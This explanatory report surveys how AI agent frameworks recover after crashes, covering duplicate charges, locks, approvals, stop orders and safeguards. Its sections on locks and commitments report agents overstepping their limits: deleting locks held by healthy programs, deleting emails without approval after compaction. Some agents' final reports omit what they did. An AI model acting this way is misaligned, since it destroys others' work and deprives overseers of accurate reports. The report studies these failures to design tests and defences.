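The tests used fixed Python steps instead of a language model, so any repeated step came from the framework. Steps with side effects increased a counter and, in many tests, also added a row to a separate database that served as an effect ledger. Some tests simulated a crash by raising an error inside the program, but Khan repeated the important ones by killing the process with SIGKILL and starting a new one.

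### Completed steps that ran again

Khan tested the releases that were current on 16 July 2026.

| Framework and version | What the documentation says | What happened on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful steps do not run again | A completed step ran again after a crash |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, with checkpoints | Completed work does not run again | A completed step ran again |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, with `@persist` | The state comes back, with no statement about repeated steps | A completed step ran again |
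| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting inside a step | The code before the wait runs again | It ran again |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | An interrupted run can resume | The run could not resume after a crash inside a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The application saves and reloads the state itself | Loading the same state twice caused no new effects |

LangGraph had saved the result of the completed step but ran the step again anyway. In the billing example, A could pay twice even though the harness had A's receipt on disk. This failure differs from the usual uncertainty about the charge to B, where no saved record shows whether the payment went through.

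The timing of the kill made little difference. Khan killed the two-step workflow after each of its five writes in turn. LangGraph always recovered, but it repeated completed work every time except after the fifth write, which completed the run. The crash failure was the same with all three storage systems Khan tried.

LangGraph did not repeat completed steps when a run paused for a person and then continued normally, so a developer who tests only this kind of pause would conclude that completed steps are safe. Tests that raise an error instead of killing the process can also mislead. In a test with two parallel branches, LangGraph kept the finished branch's result when the other branch failed and the same process retried, but not when the process had died.

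CrewAI's failure was harder to spot. In Khan's test, the first step had a side effect and added to a number in the saved state, and then the second step failed. When CrewAI restored the run, it reset the number to its starting value and ran the first step again, so the final total was correct but the side effect happened twice. If the first step had charged a customer, the customer would have paid twice and CrewAI's records would still have looked right. Khan got the same result by killing the process with SIGKILL.

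These results cover CrewAI's flows, in which a developer writes the steps as code. Khan did not test its crews, which are teams of agents, although CrewAI makes the same promise for both in its documentation.

LlamaIndex behaved as documented. It repeats the code before a wait, so its documentation includes instructions to make that code safe to repeat. When Khan put the work before the wait into a separate step, that work did not run again.

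After a crash inside a step, pydantic-graph did not repeat any effects, but only because it rejected the file it had saved and could not continue. A kill between two steps caused no problems. When steps are long, a crash at a random moment will usually fall inside one.

Each of the five frameworks behaved differently. Moving the billing agent from one to another can therefore change which charges repeat after a crash, even if the billing steps stay the same.

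### One approval, sixteen actions

LangGraph can pause a run until a person approves the next action. It correctly ignored a second copy of the approval that arrived after the run had finished, but the result was very different when several processes delivered the approval at about the same time.

Khan used between 2 and 16 processes, spread their arrivals over up to 25 milliseconds, and ran each combination ten times on two storage systems. LangGraph carried out 2,628 actions, when one action per approval would have meant 400. With 16 processes starting together, the action happened 16 times in every run.

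This happens because LangGraph does not permanently record that it has used an approval until the approved step ends. Any process that arrives before then still finds the approval waiting. Khan confirmed this by lengthening the approved step. The table shows the average number of times the action happened when four processes delivered the same approval.

| Length of the approved step | All arrive together | Arrivals spread over 0.5 s | Over 1 s | Over 3 s |
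|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Suppose the approved step sends a payment request that takes two seconds. If the manager double-clicks "approve" and a web server passes the two clicks to different processes, the customer could pay twice. LangGraph's saved state would show only one of the two payments. Khan also found that the action ran twice in all ten attempts with processes on two separate machines.

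A framework could avoid some of these conflicts by refusing to resume a run that another process may still be working on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documents that its evaluation software will not resume a run if the old job is still active or its state is unclear.

LangGraph also mishandled changed answers. Khan returned to a saved question that had already received the answer "true" and answered "false". LangGraph saved the new answer but acted on the old one. It followed the first answer in all 80 live runs with two Claude models.

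Part of the difficulty is that a second answer may be an accidental copy, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request to run the action again, which it should follow. If the two look identical, the framework has to treat them the same way and will be wrong in one case. Khan proves that choosing at random doesn't solve this, because the framework would still be wrong at least half the time for one of the two meanings. As with payments, the request needs an identifier that distinguishes a copy from a new request.

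Other results were better. In the three frameworks that could pause a run for human approval, the pending request survived a SIGKILL, and the approved action then happened once. The same kind of workflow also passed every test on DBOS, a durable execution engine.

### Do newer versions fix these problems?

Resume behaviour can change from one release to the next. Khan found that two other LangGraph bugs, which users had reported in the 1.1 series, no longer occurred in 1.2.9. But all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, had the problem with changed answers and tended to save badly formatted data without a warning. CrewAI repeated completed steps in every tested release with this restore function, up to 24 July 2026.

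Both frameworks have changed since then. ZenML, which makes software that works with LangGraph, mentions LangGraph 1.2.19. The documentation for a later release of CrewAI still says that a restored run skips completed tasks. Neither shows whether the developers have changed the behaviour Khan measured, so a team on a newer release would have to repeat the test. The 2.x versions of pydantic-graph have dropped the saving function.

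Khan's tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they affect real users. Khan also developed a tool that repairs some of them. When the paper appeared, Khan had not released the full test code, so other researchers could not immediately check the results.

### A system that restored all 80 sessions

In *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for Logos, a system they built. In Logos, each tool and each agent loop runs as a separate process. A log kept outside these processes records every step of a session, so if an agent's process dies, a new one can read the log and continue.

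The researchers killed 80 sessions, 20 at each of four points in a tool call:

- while the tool was running;
- after the tool returned, but before the log recorded the result;
- after the log recorded the result, but before Logos announced it to the other processes;
- after the announcement.

All 80 sessions recovered and finished. But with 20 sessions per point, the failure rate at any one point could be as high as 14%.

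The new process repeated the calls that the log had not recorded. These came to four rounds after a kill at either of the first two points, three after a kill at the third and two after a kill at the fourth. Jia and colleagues conclude that the sessions resumed without repeating an effect, but this holds only for tools whose calls are harmless to repeat. If a real payment service had charged B and the kill came before the log recorded the charge, the new process would send the charge again.

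Jia and colleagues exclude such payments from their guarantee. They recommend delaying an outside action until the log has saved the state it depends on, or compensating for the action afterwards. The guarantee also doesn't cover the failure of a whole machine, because Logos doesn't force its log to disk. They have not yet measured Logos across several machines.

Another of their experiments shows that a session can survive even when the task fails. They ran 200 tasks and killed a tool, rather than the agent, in 197 of them. Logos kept all 197 sessions, but the tool restarted with its data wiped. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Logos completed 60% of the 200 tasks, compared with 82.5% when no tool was killed. A version that ran its tools in separate processes but kept its session state in one host process also preserved every session, and completed 53% of the tasks.

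### Fourteen obligations that nobody wrote down

Even a framework that resumes perfectly can lose a run if the checkpoint is deleted with its container. Mastouri and colleagues looked for problems of this kind by comparing LangGraph's documentation with that of Docker, Docker Compose and Kubernetes. For example, LangGraph's 180-second shutdown exceeds Docker's ten-second grace period. Both products work as documented, but anyone combining them has to lengthen the grace period, a step missing from both products' documentation.

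A language model suggested 45 such conflicts, with quotations from the documentation. The researchers checked the quotations, rejected 11 of the suggestions and merged the rest into 14 obligations. Four concern saved state, eight concern running work, and two concern clients and outside resources.

They then examined 433 public systems that use LangGraph and include the files needed to run them in containers. At least one obligation applied to 75.5% of the systems. For ten of the 14 obligations, the researchers could judge at least some systems from their code and configuration alone.

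| What the deployment should ensure | Systems judged | Systems that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives a container replacement | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| All copies of the system use the same state | 19 | 3 (16%) |
| The database is ready before the system sets it up | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| Running work has enough time to finish before a stop | 8 | 8 (100%) |
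| The termination signal reaches the application | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| A long run saves its progress along the way | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| The server restarts after a crash | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| An update leaves at least one worker running | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Paid outside resources do not stay on after a kill | 22 | 14 (64%) |

The 37.4% refers only to systems that need to keep state between requests, such as a conversation or a paused run. Of the 99 that lost this state on a restart, 77 had no lasting storage. The other 22 had a database or similar store but never saved the agent's state to it. Another 11 systems kept their state through a restart but lost it when the platform replaced the container, which happens during an ordinary update.

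Systems that wait for a person did no better. Of the 56 the researchers could judge, 23 would lose the paused run on a restart. In one of those 23, a manager could approve a charge and find that the run waiting for approval no longer exists.

Saving state is also not enough to ensure that an interrupted job gets finished. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 (88.5%) had no mechanism to resume an interrupted run. This figure comes from reading the code, not from interrupting the systems. In 28 of the 54, the saved state would survive a restart, but nothing would resume the work. Of the other seven systems, six used a queue that hands out unfinished jobs again, and one checked for unfinished runs at startup.

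The obligation on shutdown time applied to 27 systems, but the researchers could judge only eight, all of which kept Docker's ten-second default. For four of the others, the researchers had too little information about the setup. The remaining 15 had their own shutdown procedures, so the time they needed depended on the work in progress.

### Do the predicted failures happen?

To check their predictions, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts, replacements, kills and similar events, three times each. A proxy between the system and its model could hold back a reply for up to 60 seconds so that a run was still in progress when the event came. To find out whether a conversation had survived, they checked whether its earlier messages still reached the model, which meant they didn't have to judge the model's answers.

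The researchers predicted 16 failures, and 14 occurred. They also predicted eight successes; seven occurred, and the other test was inconclusive. Both wrong predictions were about the same system, whose ready-made container image included safeguards that its public files did not show. The figures from reading code may therefore count some systems as failing when they would recover.

The runs also sometimes completed one part of recovery but failed at the next. After a kill, a system called IdeaGo still had its completed progress, but the run stayed marked as "in progress" and never continued. Another system could not resume, and when the researchers resent its request, it repeated every model call from before the kill.

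On both tested systems that used LangGraph's production server, Docker killed the server after ten seconds, before it finished its work. The server later resumed the interrupted runs by itself, and did so again after a forced update. The runs finished 10 to 221 seconds later. But the server repeated the interrupted step each time, so a payment in that step could have been made twice.

These tests confirm that the predictions are mostly reliable, but they can't show how common each failure is. The researchers chose the 12 systems to cover as many obligations as possible, and tested each obligation on only one to five of them. The 433 systems are public Python projects with at least ten GitHub stars, so they aren't typical of all agents, and companies' private deployments may be better or worse.

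In public project histories, Mastouri and colleagues found 122 repairs meant to fix or prevent failures after events such as restarts and kills. About a third of the repairs were incomplete. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish before a stop, 11 made the application respond to the termination signal but left the ten-second limit in place. Of 23 repairs for interrupted runs, 11 were incomplete, and eight of those only reported the interruption.

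### What users report

Controlled tests can miss problems that appear only in everyday use. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public evidence about recovery in 50 systems: 26 coding agents, 12 other agent systems in practical use and 12 research systems. The search covered eight recovery mechanisms, including checkpoints, undo functions, human approval and logs.

For each system and mechanism, Hapuarachchi recorded the strongest evidence the search found. The 38 practical systems and eight mechanisms make 304 combinations, and 128 of these had a report of someone using the mechanism in a real run. Only 19 of these reports described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial recovery, 45 described a failed one, and ten left the outcome unclear.

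| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Undoing the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes combined | 39 | 3 |

Of the other 26 checkpoint reports, half described a partial recovery and half described a failure. Typically, the session came back without its settings, or came back only after the user deleted old lock files by hand.

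Undo functions sometimes destroyed the user's own work or missed some of the agents' edits. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own changes, which they had not yet saved to the project's history. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. This leaves the project with a mix of old and new files, as a badly timed crash can.

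Logs did better because they don't restore anything by themselves. People used them to find out what had happened and repair it, and none of the 25 reports described a complete failure.

The research systems offered stronger guarantees than the practical systems, but for 11 of the 12, the only evidence came from benchmarks or demonstrations, with no public report of practical use. Three had tested compensation for completed outside actions, but none of the 38 practical systems offered it for an agent's actions.

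### Why one in 27 is not a success rate

For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users came from GitHub issue trackers, where people report problems and have no reason to write about sessions that resume normally.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose users resume 100,000 sessions, and 99% of them recover fully. If users report one in 20 failures, the 1,000 failures lead to 50 reports. If they report one in 50,000 successes, the 99,000 successes lead to about two. Only about one report in 26 would then describe a full recovery, almost the same as in Hapuarachchi's sample, even though resuming nearly always worked. The true rate could also be much lower than 99%, and we can't tell which is the case from the reports alone.

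Counting one result per system and mechanism adds to the problem, because it gives a coding agent with millions of successful resumes the same weight as one that hardly anyone uses.

Two language models independently graded the evidence for all 400 combinations of system and mechanism and gave the same grade in 298. Other model-based agents settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade and outcome. No second person graded the evidence independently.

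The reports are still useful for choosing what to test, since they describe failures that lab researchers might not think of, such as an undo function that misses a helper agent's edits. Calculating a real success rate would require counting every attempt to resume, including unreported ones. Developers of coding agents could collect this data from their own systems, but Hapuarachchi found that they seldom publish measurements of how well recovery works.

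## Do restarted agents respect locks, approvals and earlier promises?

Even when a framework restores every saved step of a run, the new process can conflict with arrangements made before the crash. The billing agent may have locked the batch, rented a computer, promised the finance manager an update and received permission to charge B. None of these ends automatically when the process stops, so the restarted agent has to work out which still apply. Researchers have rarely tested this by killing an agent, and most evidence comes from agents that kept running.

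### When a lock outlives its owner

An ordinary lock stays in place until its holder releases it, so a killed agent can block its own replacement. In the public reports that Hapuarachchi collected, some users could resume a session only after deleting old lock files by hand. The usual remedy is a *lease*, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989. If the agent stops, its replacement takes over when the lease expires.

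However, the holder of an expired lease may still be running. As with the etcd locks described earlier, a paused program may resume work without detecting that its lease has expired. According to Kleppmann (2016), the database HBase used to have this bug. The same thing could happen to an agent if an operator force-deletes its pod but the process survives.

Suppose the billing agents record payments in a shared file, and a lease on the file lasts 60 seconds:

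| Time | Old agent | New agent | Shared file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Takes the lease and reads the file | | A paid; B and C owe |
| 10 s | Pauses just before saving the file | | A paid; B and C owe |
| 60 s | Its lease expires | | A paid; B and C owe |
| 65 s | | Takes the lease and reads the file | A paid; B and C owe |
| 90 s | | Has charged B and C, and saves the file | A, B and C paid |
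| 100 s | Wakes up and saves its old version | | A paid; B and C owe |

The next run that relies on this file will charge B and C again. Checking the lease just before saving would not have helped, because the old agent could pause between the check and the save. The network can also delay a write until after the lease has expired. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

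The lock service can solve this problem by issuing a *fencing token*, a number that increases every time it grants the lease. If the old agent has token 33, the new one gets 34. Each agent sends its token with every request, and the file store rejects any token lower than the highest it has received. At 100 seconds, it would reject the old agent's write. The new agent should also send its token when it reads the file, because the store can't reject 33 until it has received 34.

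Tokens protect only the resources that check them. A payment service that doesn't check them would still accept a charge from the old agent, so the charge also needs an idempotency key. Some locks also don't provide a number that can serve as a token. Kleppmann criticised Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, partly for this reason, although Redlock's author published a rebuttal.

### Do agents delete locks that are still in use?

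A restarted agent that finds a lock may delete it. This is right if the lock is stale, but harmful if another program still relies on it.

The closest test so far is *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran 17 models in three coding harnesses on 268 cases where a healthy program already held something the agent needed. The agent was technically able to stop that program, but nobody had given it permission. In the cases with locks and reservations, agents deliberately interfered in 52.5% of runs. In 54.5%, the agent completed its own task and the other program failed, though this figure can include accidental damage. This second rate ranged from 31% to 73% across combinations of model and harness.

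In one run, the version control system Git reported that another process held the lock file index.lock. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", deleted the lock and took over the other process's work.

The agents often knew about the conflict and interfered anyway. Across all resource types, they interfered in 68.5% of runs in which they explicitly recognised the conflict and 36.1% of the others, so better detection alone wouldn't protect the other program. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent that misses a conflict has less reason to act on it. When agents deliberately took over a resource, 31.9% of their final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor what they had done about it.

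Some developers try to prevent this with instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose prompt tells it to find out which process holds a lock file instead of deleting the file. Xie and colleagues tested a more general request to avoid affecting existing work. It lowered deliberate interference by about seven percentage points, but agents still interfered in half of the runs.

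In a small experiment in *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), software that checked ownership protected existing work much better than an instruction to agents did. With the instruction, two small models made unauthorised takeovers in 73.3% of cases. When software checked each action against a register of owners, they made none, and the share of cases in which both tasks survived rose from 21.7% to 91.7%. A lock that made agents take turns but didn't record who owned what worked no better than no protection.

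LeaseGuard has two weaknesses that matter after a restart. If a healthy owner doesn't renew its lease in time, LeaseGuard lets another task destroy the owner's work. LeaseGuard also identifies an owner by its task and account, which a paused agent and its replacement would probably share, so it could treat both as the rightful owner. A fencing token would distinguish between them.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent system that records ownership and activity separately. A lock file shows who owns a project, while a regularly renewed lease shows whether the owner is working, idle or waiting for a person. If the system can't tell, it reports "unknown". With only one record for both, a dead worker could appear to be running, or the system could tell a person trying to stop an agent that nothing is running.

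ClashBench's results don't directly predict what a restarted agent would do. Its agents had no earlier run that could have left a lock behind, while a restarted agent has good reason to suspect that a lock is its own. Every lock holder in ClashBench was also healthy, so an agent that never touched a lock would look perfectly safe. After a crash, the same agent might wait forever for a lock that nothing will release.

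A crash test therefore needs two cases with identical lock files. In both, the tester kills an agent that holds a lock and then restarts it. In the first case the lock's holder is dead, while in the second another worker has taken over the lock and is still using it. The agent passes only if it clears the abandoned lock and leaves the active one alone. The tester should first confirm that the agent's tools can distinguish the two cases.

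The tester can check the file store separately by pausing the old worker, letting a new one save its work, and then waking the old one. The database etcd includes a small demonstration of this, available in a copy hosted by Chromium. One program simulates the client with an expired lease, and another simulates the storage that rejects its request.

### Machines that nobody switches off

Unlike a leftover lock, a rented computer left running after an agent is killed costs money. From reading the code, Mastouri and colleagues judged that a kill would leave sandboxes or other paid resources running in 14 of the 22 systems they could assess. They didn't test this because it would have required paid accounts with the providers.

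The restarted agent could clean up only if it can identify which resources it created. Suppose it rented a machine and was stopped before saving the machine's ID. It may find several machines in the company's account and have no record of which one it rented. Leaving them all running wastes money, but deleting the wrong one could destroy somebody else's work.

The loss of the DataTalks.Club database, described earlier, shows how serious the second mistake can be, although it did not involve a crash. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the site's owner, Alexey Grigorev, explains that he was using a new laptop and wanted a second project to share the first one's network to save money. Tom's Hardware reports that the coding agent had advised against sharing, and that Grigorev forgot to provide the Terraform state file, which described the existing systems and served as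 the record of ownership. A restarted agent that has lost its list of resources runs the same risk when it tries to clean up.

A tester can kill the agent just after a simulated cloud provider creates a machine, but before the harness saves the machine's ID. The account should also contain a similar machine owned by another team. After a set time, the tester checks the provider's list of machines. The restarted agent should have reused or deleted its old machine and left the other team's alone. The cost of the abandoned machine is its hourly price multiplied by the time from the kill to the deletion.

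### Three kinds of commitment

A crash can also erase commitments that exist only in a conversation. The billing agent might have three:

- a **promise** to a user, such as telling the finance manager that it will report any failed payment by noon;
- a **standing instruction**, such as not charging C until Friday;
- a **pending duty**, such as emailing the summary once all three payments have receipts.

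A restarted agent that forgets a promise to report back, or a duty it had taken on, leaves someone waiting for news or a job unfinished. Forgetting a standing instruction is often worse because the agent may do something it was expressly told not to do.

The best evidence on standing instructions comes from *compaction*, in which a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to make room for more text. The process keeps running, but the model is in much the same position as one restarted from a summary.

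*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a test in which the model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The researchers used 20 random seeds and five such messages. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards deleted emails without approval in 30% of sessions. In one of these, the summary left out the need for approval.

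Forgetting is not always the cause, however. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) followed 269 constraints in a dataset called SWE-chat and checked what agents did after compaction:

| | Summary kept the constraint | Summary dropped the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Process instructions broken | 3 of 19 | 4 of 7 |
| All constraints broken | 26 of 137 (19%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The gap for process instructions is larger, but it rests on only 26 cases. Another 24 dropped constraints never became relevant again, so losing them did no visible harm. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 committed most of its violations before the first compaction. An agent can break a rule that is still in its context, which is another reason to compare crashed runs with uninterrupted ones.

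The test can use the scoring method from *Governance Decay* (2026), which checks separately whether an instruction survived compaction and whether the agent obeyed it. To measure obedience, a program checks the agent's tool calls for forbidden effects, such as an email to an outside address. For billing, the tester would give the agent all three commitments, kill it, and restart it with a message that says only "continue". The payment ledger would show whether the agent charged C before Friday. The tester would then move the simulated clock past noon and past Friday to see whether the agent keeps its promise, charges C and sends the summary.

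### What interrupted voice agents forget

Tests of voice agents come closest to measuring whether agents keep promises and carry out pending duties. But these tests interrupt the agent's speech without killing any process, so the agent keeps its memory and only has to return to what it was doing.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents in 140 simulated conversations each. In some conversations, the user asked for five things and then changed the request while the tools were still running. The table shows how often the agents reported every result still due, averaged across the five agents.

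| Change to the request | All required results reported |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One result becomes urgent | 68% |
| The user withdraws one request | 74% |
| The user adds a request | 59% |

The agents usually handled the addition. Three of them reported the added result every time, but reported everything they were supposed to report in only 50% to 75% of cases. The best agent scored 75% to 80% on each of the three kinds of change but only 55% across all three, which suggests that a scenario counted as a success only if the agent succeeded in all three versions.

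After a request was withdrawn, one agent, GPT Live 1.0, still reported the result in 60% of cases. Similarly, a restarted agent could make a cancelled payment if it remembers the original order but not the cancellation.

In other conversations, the user interrupted the agent as it read out a list of five results. When the user asked for a pause, the agents later returned to the list in 74% of cases on average. When the user asked a question, every agent answered it, but they returned to the list in only 49% of cases on average. Four of the five agents left out at least 23% of the information overall, while GPT Live 1.0 left out 3.5%.

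He and colleagues point to a possible cause that also applies to crashes. The agent may have sent audio that the user's device had not yet played when the interruption came. If the agent treats everything it sent as heard, it skips information the user never received. Similarly, an agent that records "manager informed" before the email goes out can wrongly assume after a restart that the manager was told.

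*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 configurations of audio models on procedures such as processing an insurance claim. A user interrupted with a relevant detail, a correction, an objection, an unrelated question, a demand to hurry up, or a sound such as "mm-hm". A language model judged whether the next reply dealt with the interruption and resumed the procedure correctly. Pass rates ranged from 39.5% to 70.4%.

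Agents struggled with even the smallest interruption, an "mm-hm". They only had to finish their sentence, but OpenAI's models did so correctly in 7% to 31% of cases. Newer models don't necessarily recover better. Google's Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in 62% to 68% of cases, but its newer Gemini 3 models did so in only 13% to 32%.

Skill at the task didn't guarantee good recovery either. GPT Realtime 2 made more progress on the task than an older model, GPT-4o Audio, in 73% of comparisons, but had a slightly lower recovery pass rate (62% compared with 65%). Continuing a spoken sentence is a different skill from resuming a billing job, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a restarted agent would neglect an obligation. But they show that an agent with its full history can still lose track of its obligations.

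### Used approvals and old permissions

Restoring an agent can bring back an approval it has already used. The agent then has permission to charge B again and doesn't remember the first charge.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues argue that an agent can be unsafe to resume even if its checkpoint was restored correctly. Safe resumption also requires what they call *execution continuity*, which means that the agent's files, decisions and permissions could have occurred together in a run without a restore. For example, an agent may keep the result of a security check while its files return to a version from before the check. Both are genuine, but the result doesn't apply to those files. Across 1,735 task executions on five systems, they found that such failures were common, though the type depended on what each system's checkpoints covered.

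In a small experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested whether an approval could be used again after an agent was restored. A simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted a used one in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse, because the list was stored outside the agent and the restore did not affect it. Zheng and colleagues also propose a defence called ACRFence, which would record irreversible actions outside the agent and compare later requests with that record, but they have not built it.

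Ordinary software can have this problem too. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report that a single-use token reappeared after a restore in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys. *Resume Means Resume* showed that resuming a second time can also repeat an approved action, even if the second resume includes a changed decision.

Permission settings can also change when a session resumes. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the permission mode, which determines what an agent may do without asking, did not carry over to the resumed session. Returning to the default is inconvenient but safe if the old session's permissions were broader, but if the user had tightened them, the resumed agent could do more without asking than the user intended.

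All three agents also loaded their saved conversation without checking whether anyone had altered it. A line in that conversation recording the manager's approval of a charge is therefore weak evidence that the manager approved it. A resumed agent should get its current permissions from a system it cannot edit.

A test can cover both used and withdrawn approvals. The manager approves one charge to B and one to C. The tester kills the agent after it charges B, and the manager withdraws the approval for C while the agent is down. The tester restores a checkpoint from just after the approvals. The ledger should show one charge to B and none to C. An agent that refuses every charge after the restart would also pass, so repeating the test without the withdrawal shows whether the agent can still use a valid approval.

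### A crash is not a stop order

Users normally want an agent to continue its work after a crash. But if an operator stopped the agent because it was charging the wrong customers, resuming would be harmful. A crash and a deliberate stop can leave identical checkpoints, so the harness needs a separate record of why the run ended.

Mastouri and colleagues note that Docker treats its own kill command as a stop by the user, so it does not apply the policy that restarts a crashed container. But this distinction applies only to the container, not the job inside it. In their tests of LangGraph's production server, runs interrupted by an ordinary stop later resumed automatically. This is useful after an update, but an operator who stopped the server to end a job might find the job running again after the next start.

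A stop can also fail immediately. In all five of Li and colleagues' runs, Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, while Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. A scheduled task in Claude Code also remained scheduled after a session resumed, although it did not run in the non-interactive mode the researchers used. These results apply to particular versions, and the researchers have told the companies about them.

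The right action after a restart depends on why the run ended:

| Why the run ended | What the new process should do |
|---|---|
| Crash or machine failure | Reconcile unfinished actions, then continue |
| Planned update | Continue from the saved state |
| Operator paused the job | Look up what happened, but change nothing until the operator allows it |
| Operator cancelled the job | Start no new work, and clean up only as far as the operator has authorised |

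A cancelled job may still need attention. If B has paid but the ticket is missing, the company may want to record the payment or refund it. The agent can report this without changing anything and let the operator decide.

To test whether a restarted agent obeys a stop order, the tester interrupts the agent at the same point in two sets of runs. In one set, the process crashes. In the other, an operator cancels the job with the product's normal stop control. The tester then checks the operating system's list of processes, because the stop control may have reported success while the agent was still working, and kills anything still running. In both sets, the tester restarts the whole system and waits long enough for any queue or schedule to start the work again. The crashed job should finish, and the cancelled one should cause no further charges, tickets or emails.

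## Which safeguards make recovery safer, and what do they cost?

If the agent is killed while charging B, it can't tell after restarting whether B has paid, and the safe next step is different in each case. Wang (2026) calls this *operational ambiguity* in *Callability Is Not Operability*. It exists when two histories *h* and *h′* give the agent the same observation, Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*), but have no safe action in common, *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅.

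Two kinds of remedy follow from the definition. Looking up B's charges can make the two observations different, so the agent learns which history is real. An idempotency key leaves the observations the same but lets the agent safely resend the request with the same key in both cases. Both remedies need information that survives the kill.

### Recording, labelling and checking each charge

A harness can protect the charge to B in five steps:

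1. The model asks to charge B $100.
2. The harness gives the action an identifier, computes an idempotency key, and saves both with the full request. It marks the action as "in progress".
3. The harness sends the request with the key.
4. The payment service checks that the key is new, charges B and stores the key with the charge.
5. The harness saves the receipt and marks the action as "complete".

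After a restart, the harness goes through its log before it calls the model:

| What the harness finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No entry for B | Lets the agent charge B as normal |
| B complete, with a receipt | Moves on to C |
| B in progress, and the service shows the charge | Saves the receipt and moves on to C |
| B in progress, and the service confirms that the request can no longer take effect | Sends the saved request with the same key |
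| B in progress, and the service can't tell | Resends with the same key if the service honours keys, or else gives the case to a person |

The last three rows show reconciliation, which needs to happen before the model runs. If the model runs first, it might repeat the charge request, and the harness could treat the repeat as a new action and give it a new key.

The harness should also assign the key, since models sometimes generate a new key for an old action. In Xu's runtime, the key is a digest, or fixed-length fingerprint, of the action's identifier and the content of the request. Two separate $100 charges to B have different identifiers, so they get different keys, whereas keys based on content alone would be identical.

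### Preventing duplicates is not the same as recovering

Xu compared four versions of the runtime to find out what each of these safeguards contributes. The simplest, *fail-open*, carries out actions even without valid authorisation and keeps no lasting record of them. The *fail-closed* version rejects unauthorised actions. The *logging* version also saves its authorisations and an ordinary log. The *full* version rejects unauthorised actions and adds a log of intended and completed actions, idempotency keys, reconciliation, and evidence of each result, sealed so that tampering can be detected. Three further versions each lacked one part of the full version: the action log, reconciliation or sealing.

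Xu injected ten types of fault:

| Fault | What it would mean for the charge to B |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated authorisation | The manager has withdrawn approval |
| Crash after saving the intention | The request never goes out |
| Crash just before the effect | The request is on its way, but B has not paid |
| Reply lost or delayed | B has paid, but no receipt arrives |
| Crash after the effect | B has paid, but the log still shows "in progress" |
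| Error while saving evidence | The runtime has the receipt but can't store it |
| Error while recording completion | The log never changes to "complete" |
| Pause, resume or hard stop | Somebody interrupts the job |
| Repeated request | The same charge arrives twice |
| Tampering with evidence | Somebody alters the stored receipt |

The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and changing the status of a case. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. On each, 4,000 had no fault, 2,250 tested the main faults, 1,075 tested the reduced versions and 188 focused on recovery. The two platforms gave the same counts in the main comparisons:

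| Version | Repeated effects | Outcome unclear after a crash | Effects without a completed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full, without the action log | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 170 of 170 |
| Full, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 170 |

The totals differ because some comparisons include more types of fault.

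The version without reconciliation never repeated an effect, but after a crash it never determined what had happened. In the billing example, B would have paid exactly once, but the harness would still list the charge as "in progress" and couldn't open the ticket or send the email, because both depend on B's payment. Recovery also requires the runtime to determine the outcome and finish the job.

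The result of 100 out of 100 partly reflects a design choice. When this runtime receives a request for an unfinished action, it reports the outcome as ambiguous and doesn't resend the request. If the payment service returns the original receipt for a repeated key, a harness could resend the request and use the reply to resolve the ambiguity.

Without the action log, the runtime recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version. The target service still recognised repeated keys, so there were no duplicates, but the runtime had no completed record of what it had done. Xu removed four related functions together in this test, so it can't show which of them matters most.

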